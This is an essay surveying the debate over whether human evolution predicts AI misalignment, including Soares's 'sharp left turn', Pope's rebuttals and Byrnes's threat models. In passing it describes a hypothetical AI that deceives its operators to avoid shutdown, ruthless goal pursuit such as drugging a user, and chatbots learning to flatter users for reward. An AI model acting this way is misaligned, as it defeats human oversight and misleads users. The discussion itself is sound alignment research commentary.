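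Another commenter suspected that fitness itself was too hard to instill as a value, so evolution produced hunger, lust and affection instead, and even then only over millions of generations in which a failed attempt did little harm. A second participant found this encouraging, because people easily learn to value food, sex and love from frequent feedback within their own lives, and developers could choose targets that are just as easy. The first commenter answered that some people care about philosophy, or about the very distant future, without any such feedback. The second credited this to thousands of years of culture, which an AI could learn by imitating human thought. The disagreement comes down to whether honesty and concern for others are easy to learn to value, like food, or hard, like fitness. They can come up in every conversation, but the people rating an AI's answers often can't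 tell honesty from a convincing imitation.

Others defend the comparison with evolution as a way to notice how training can go wrong, after which we can set evolution aside and study AI directly. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 essay that responds partly to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts only that evolution shows a process can select for one thing and produce a creature that wants another. The essay argues that stronger conclusions require evolution and AI training to be alike in the relevant ways, and that they aren't. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, another reply to the book, proposes that training a model for a task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection, because breeders choose what to select for and can change course if they dislike the results.

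The minimal version is correct, and it refutes the view that good training scores guarantee good goals. But it doesn't show how often training goes wrong, or how badly. It also doesn't depend on evolution, since human learning provides examples too. Pope pointed out that most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed someone they loved. They have come to value things other than reward, which makes them misaligned with the signal that trained them.

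### The same comparison, opposite forecasts

Pope found this kind of misalignment fairly reassuring, because a person who grew up loving dogs and then gained great power would be unlikely to wipe dogs out. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5%. Byrnes also thinks human learning is the better comparison, but he is far more pessimistic.

Byrnes set out his reasons in *My AGI Threat Model*, published the same month as his post on evolution. It describes a "genome = code" AGI, in which programmers write the reward function. He still expected such a system to acquire the wrong goals by default.

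One reason is that rewards are ambiguous. If programmers penalise an AI whenever they catch it lying, it may learn that lying is bad or that getting caught is bad. The system can also misjudge what caused a reward. Byrnes gives the example of the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies on a date and thought she was in love when she was actually coming down with flu. An AGI might also behave well for seven years, then read a philosophy book and revise its ideas so thoroughly that it no longer values human lives above those of ants. He expected programmers to make these problems worse by using simple rewards, such as points for correct answers to maths problems, because these are good enough for publishing papers and raising money.

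Byrnes restated his forecast in February 2026, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence, or AI well beyond human ability). He argues that an AI has only two practical ways to achieve impressive things: imitating people, or searching for whatever actions bring about its goals. The second way is ruthless by default. A system with the goal of making its user happy may forcibly drug them. Humans also search for ways to get what they want, but evolution gave them social instincts, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to give an AI an equivalent. He is among those who consider even a 50% chance of human survival wildly optimistic if AI development continues.

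This exposes a weakness in Pope's use of human learning. Almost everyone he can observe has those social instincts, so he can infer little from even billions of human lives about what a learner without the instincts would value. His own answer about the snake suggests that such a learner might value something very different. If Byrnes is right that the instincts are intricate, developers are unlikely to reproduce them by accident.

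Pope's best answer is that training language models on human writing may make up for the missing instincts. Byrnes agrees that these models are not ruthless by default, because he thinks they get nearly all their abilities from imitation. He predicts that they will either fail to go far beyond human knowledge or become ruthless when someone changes them so that they can. A commenter objected that a model which begins by imitating people might keep humanlike goals as further training makes it better at achieving them. Byrnes replied that the influence of imitation would fade over a long enough period of independent discovery. Neither had an experiment to settle the matter. The question is pressing now that companies use reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning.

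### Evidence from trained models

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares arguing from evolution today to estimating the deaths in a current war from the average for all wars, when even poor reports from the war itself would be better evidence. Its author expected in 2015 that any AI capable of remotely intelligent behaviour would have goals that were easy to observe, but language models turned out to be able to hold intelligent conversations with little or no goal-directed behaviour. This is less reassuring about models that carry out long tasks, because they have to pursue goals to do so. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes cites the experience of researchers who built reinforcement learning agents before language models became dominant, and whose agents pursued their objectives ruthlessly unless the programmers went out of their way to prevent it.

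Both sides can cite a more recent case, chatbots that flatter their users. Developers wanted models that help people but got models that seek approval, which is the kind of failure Yudkowsky warned about. But *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* acknowledges on its website that training often rewarded the flattery itself. The case therefore also fits Pope's account of ice cream, because the models learned to do more of what had earned them a reward.

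## Does human evolution tell us that AI capabilities will suddenly outrun alignment?

An AI could finish training with acceptable goals and lose them later as its abilities grow. Soares predicted this in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) and called it the sharp left turn. He expects some team to train an AI that generalises far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He thinks its alignment will then turn out to be shallow. Suppose developers have trained a system, in games and simulations, to let its operators switch it off. After the turn, it still judges situations accurately, but it starts trying to avoid shutdown, deceiving its operators if that helps.

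Soares uses human history to support both halves of this prediction. His precedent for the sudden jump in capabilities is that humans reached the Moon, and far outperform other animals on measures such as airspeed and cargo capacity, even though natural selection never selected them for rocketry. He cites humans' indifference to genetic fitness, which persisted even once they could reason about it, as a precedent for the failure of alignment.

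Soares also gives a reason that doesn't depend on history. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks training corrects bad reasoning far more reliably than it corrects wrong goals. The prediction is hard to test because, in his view, good behaviour before the turn is little evidence about behaviour after it. He admits that sceptics may therefore stay sceptical until it is too late.

### Pope's explanation of the human leap

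Quintin Pope replied in April 2023 with *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He agreed that humans had taken a sharp left turn, but thought the cause was peculiar to evolution. An animal learns throughout its life, but what it learns is lost when it dies. Its offspring inherit only genes, which selection changes slightly in each generation. Humans got around this through culture, which lets each generation pass on some of what it has learned for the next to build on.

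Pope estimated how much difference this made. He assumed that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. A year has roughly 30 million seconds, so one brain makes

2 × 20 × 30 million = 1.2 billion updates

in the time that natural selection makes one. If culture preserves only 1 part in 10,000 of this learning, that still leaves 120,000 updates' worth, so culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. This assumes that a brain update stores at least as much information as a generation of selection, which Pope thought likely. The 1 in 10,000 is a guess, but his conclusion doesn't depend much on it. At one in a million, culture would still be 1,200 times faster.

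On this account, humans leapt ahead because they stopped losing nearly everything they learned, without needing a sudden improvement in their brains. Pope saw no comparable waste in AI development, where most of the computing power goes into training the model itself. He wrote that repeating the human case for the same reasons would take an obviously dangerous design. A developer would have to deliberately build an inner learner whose training objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation power than the process that shapes it, and let it run unsupervised.

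Pope still thought AI might advance very quickly, either because AIs could contribute to AI research or because they could seek out new training data, for example by running rapid cycles of biology experiments. He expected either route to produce a smaller jump than culture gave humans, and expected alignment methods to mostly keep working. For the research route, he listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and expected none of the advances to ruin any of the techniques. He thought the data route was riskier, because models get their values largely from their data, and training them on the output of earlier models could have unpredictable effects.

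The essay won one of two $50,000 first prizes in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. The contest received 135 entries. Schukraft (2023) noted in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### Is the human case still evidence?

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, thought Pope had the history wrong. Many animals pass on more than their genes. Parents teach, the young imitate them, and beavers leave dams behind. If passing on what a brain had learned was so valuable, why did only humans' abilities grow so suddenly? Kulveit thought culture might be a second evolutionary process, in which ideas compete to spread, and he thought nobody really knows what started it. He imagined ancestors who could already pass on plenty of information but gained little from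 it until they found a particular string of 128 bits. If the real history was like that, a sudden jump doesn't require a huge stock of wasted learning.

Pope answered that the channels through which animals pass on what they learn are already full, so each generation gets the same head start, whereas human culture keeps growing. He added that he didn't need to explain why humans in particular crossed the threshold, so long as what followed depended on the earlier waste of each generation's learning.

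This answers the beaver example, but AI could still waste learning in a similar way. Kulveit pointed out that someone could explain a new idea to GPT-4, open a new chat, and find that GPT-4 had not retained it. Whatever a popular model works out across its enormous number of conversations is lost unless someone saves it or trains on it. This is at least partly like animals dying with their knowledge. A method for keeping and combining all this learning might bring a larger jump than Pope expected.

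Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disagreed with Pope, arguing that a precedent can still be evidence when we know how it came about. If civilisation had instead developed steadily over millions of years, and people had mostly tried to maximise their genetic fitness, a sharp left turn in AI would look less likely. He reasoned that the actual history should therefore make one look more likely.

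Pope replied that the human leap is evidence for a general tendency towards sharp left turns only if the leap would have been less likely without that tendency. He thought evolution's waste made the leap almost certain anyway, so the disagreement depends on how likely it was without the tendency. Someone who gives the tendency a 20% chance, and thinks it would have guaranteed the leap, should move to only about 24% if they think the leap was 80% likely without it. If they share Kulveit's doubts and put that likelihood at 20%, they should move to about 56%. Pope's title is literally true only if the leap was just as likely without the tendency, but a large update is justified only if his explanation is badly incomplete.

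After companies began training models to reason at length, a commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* asked whether very long chains of thought met Pope's three conditions. Another commenter saw two differences from evolution. Developers can train on the content of the reasoning, whereas animals could not pass on their experiences through their genes. The model also doesn't start each chain from nothing, because its weights already represent human values. But this commenter expected developers to give up the first advantage by letting models reason in something other than human language.

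### Generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes entered the debate at length in January 2025 with *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He cited his 2021 post and agreed with Pope that evolution differs too much from AGI training to teach us much about it. But he thought Pope's account of human progress covered only how people generate ideas and pass them on. In his view, it left out that people also select the ideas that work and keep building on them without any obvious limit.

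People can select ideas by testing them against new evidence or by what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know. Evolution can select only by testing. Mathematicians relied mostly on discernment to build modern mathematics, since they had no software to check their proofs.

Byrnes had raised a version of this point in 2023, in the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He wrote that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaZero also improved without outside data, by playing games against itself, and became superhuman within days. Byrnes thought a general system that learned this way might take off just as fast. Pope replied that such learning requires a system to be better at recognising good work than at producing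 it, so that it can train on its best attempts. Byrnes now added that the ability to recognise good work also improves with practice, even without outside confirmation.

Byrnes also rejected Pope's suggestion that the supply of new data would limit how far an AI could get. Some scientists make far more progress than others from the same amount of measurement, and he thinks this is because they better understand what to measure and what the results mean.

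### A designer who goes away

To show how the three ingredients could undermine alignment, Byrnes imagines a demigod called Ev who sets out 100,000 years ago to design humans who are good at spreading their genes. She writes a learning algorithm for the brain and adds innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests groups of people in Africa, makes some adjustments, and then leaves the humans alone until 2025.

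When she returns, people's brains work as she designed them, but some people care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky. Others take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, or satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Byrnes thinks she would have struggled to predict any of this in detail, even though she designed every drive herself.

In Byrnes's "genome = code" analogy, Ev represents the programmers, and her absence represents a period in which AGIs work things out without people understanding and approving each step. The humans in the story caused their own distribution shift, because each discovery gave them options that Ev had never tested. Experiments and failed plans kept their beliefs accurate in the new conditions, but nothing similar kept their behaviour in line with what Ev wanted. Byrnes therefore reaches a conclusion close to Soares's without treating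 gradient descent as a kind of evolution.

Pope had already rejected attempts to rescue the analogy by giving programmers the role of evolution, because programmers and evolution select designs for such different reasons. This objection weakens Byrnes's story about Ev only to a limited extent. The story requires that a fixed learning algorithm with fixed drives can produce wants that are very hard to foresee, and human history supports that however the drives came about. But we can't use the story to estimate how often programmers will be surprised, or how badly, because Byrnes invented Ev and decided what she would fail to predict. He hopes that real programmers will do better, though he expects some to be careless about the drives they install.

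Byrnes is less committed than Soares to the view that AI capabilities will make a single dramatic leap. He would bet on a transition more gradual than one training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years, but he expects people to waste that time.

### Would Ev be pleased?

Byrnes used Ev to consider the arguments of several writers who had disputed Soares's claim that humans abandoned genetic fitness. Kaj Sotala emphasised that our innate drives still work much as they did, since we still like sweet tastes, eat when hungry and want sex. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace thought evolution had done fairly well overall, because humans have not gone extinct, most still want children, and their descendants may settle the universe.

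Byrnes accepted these facts but thought behaviour had still moved a long way from maximising fitness. Most countries have birth rates well below the replacement rate of roughly 2.1 children per woman, and people who truly wanted to spread their genes would bid their life savings to become sperm donors. He thought there was no answer to whether Ev would be pleased. If people replaced their DNA with an artificial molecule that prevented cancer, she might be delighted or appalled, depending on what she had originally wanted, and her design is consistent with either aim.

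AI developers don't have this difficulty with the outcome they most need to avoid, because they know they want humanity to survive. One commenter was encouraged that people still avoid injury around cars, which their ancestors never encountered, because the original drive to avoid injury was so strong. The commenter argued that training will discourage almost every AI from killing people, so an AI might do very strange things and still not exterminate anyone.

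This is a reasonable argument, but a drive can survive after it stops producing the behaviour its designer wanted. Byrnes observed that technology tends to satisfy our drives more and more directly, as ice cream and fentanyl do. The trend is not inevitable, since people have recognised some of these traps and cut back, as they did with smoking.

### Can people keep watch?

Beren Millidge and Pope argue that alignment generalises further than capabilities, the reverse of what Soares predicts. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he knows he is against making one. An AI that has learned human preferences could apply them to things nobody can do yet, and could ask when unsure.

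Byrnes accepts that this would work if the AI's motivation to follow those preferences were robust. He doubts whether that motivation would last while the AI kept changing its own concepts and options. He argues that testing before release can't settle this because the AI will go on learning. The relevant comparison is with how a person's values change over decades, not while answering one question.

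Supervision during use is more promising, since developers can stay involved, whereas Ev was absent for 100,000 years. Byrnes is happy with how people supervise AI today, but he thinks it works because people still do much of the selecting and accumulating. He expects someone to build AIs that don't need this help. He also doubts that AIs will solve alignment for us first, because an AI able to replace human alignment researchers would already have the abilities that make the problem urgent.

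An AI might also run the whole process by itself and remain obedient. Byrnes thinks this wouldn't happen by default but isn't hopeless. But he doesn't think obedience would be enough. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses that he believes carries far more risk than benefit, and an obedient AI would help with it. To talk them out of it, an AI would need good judgement of its own, which it couldn't get just by following their preferences. His alternative is to give AIs humanlike social drives and accept where their thinking leads, much as people entrust the future to the next generation.

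Another commenter thought Byrnes had underestimated how much better developers can do than Ev. Ev gave humans a few crude drives, whereas language models learn from millions of personal stories, court judgments and works of philosophy. If models also improve gradually, developers can find mistakes in one generation and correct them in the next. Byrnes replied that evidence from today's models can't settle the question, because they have not yet gone through the transition he is worried about. His argument is therefore almost as hard to test as Soares's, unless we can tell when the transition has begun.

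### The three ingredients in late 2026

In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that public AI models did not have all three ingredients "to any significant degree". They could generate ideas and often tell whether an idea made sense. But because their weights were fixed during use, they had no lasting way to discard their mistakes and build on the rest without further training.

AI has since made great progress on problems whose answers a computer can check. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), along with a version in the language Lean that a computer can check line by line. Byrnes had expected AIs to improve at mathematics this way, because Lean provides unlimited and perfect feedback. But the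 models found the proof a day before the Lean version existed, which suggests that they could reason correctly through a difficult argument without a checker. They may have learned to do so from problems with checkable answers. If so, models can apply discernment they learned with a checker to problems where they don't have one, at least in mathematics.

It doesn't seem to have spread to judging research. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between the AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%, but with so few pairs, luck could ordinarily produce a score as high as about 60%. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*) and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The experts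 may be wrong about some of the proposals, but Byrnes expected models without a checker to struggle with this kind of question.

Accumulation is harder to assess. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Developers still normally have to train a public model's discoveries into a later version. An AI company and its models may therefore have all three ingredients together, but people are still part of the process.

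Byrnes had changed his position only slightly by early 2026. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he told the podcast host, Liron, that he no longer said language models would "plateau", because they could keep improving in some ways while never matching people in others. He supposed their abilities would have surprised him if he had been forced to guess beforehand. But he still thought they struggled more the further a task was from their training data.

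In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, also from 2026, Byrnes turned his old example of linear algebra into a proposed experiment, which nobody had run. Researchers would train a language model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then give it the textbooks and ask it to extend the subject. He predicted that it would fail because it would have to make sense of the textbooks again for each word it produced, in a limited number of processing steps. One critic replied that the model could write itself explanations suited to how it reads, and build on those. Byrnes answered that its notes would just be another textbook it couldn't understand.

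Both statements came before OpenAI's October proof. The proof weakens his case but doesn't refute it, because a model can solve a famous problem by combining concepts that people already had. The evidence against him would be stronger if a model developed a new field over many months, with its own concepts, and kept building on those concepts without people choosing what it retained.

Rapid progress in AI research would not by itself show this. Byrnes distinguishes autonomous learning from AIs building better AIs, which he compares to early humans breeding more intelligent descendants. Humans instead went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with essentially the same brains. Soares likewise says that a sharp left turn doesn't require an AI to improve its own design. AIs that design better successors would be following Pope's research route, and they could make a lot of progress without any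 single model having all three ingredients. They might also discover the learning algorithm that gives a later model all three.
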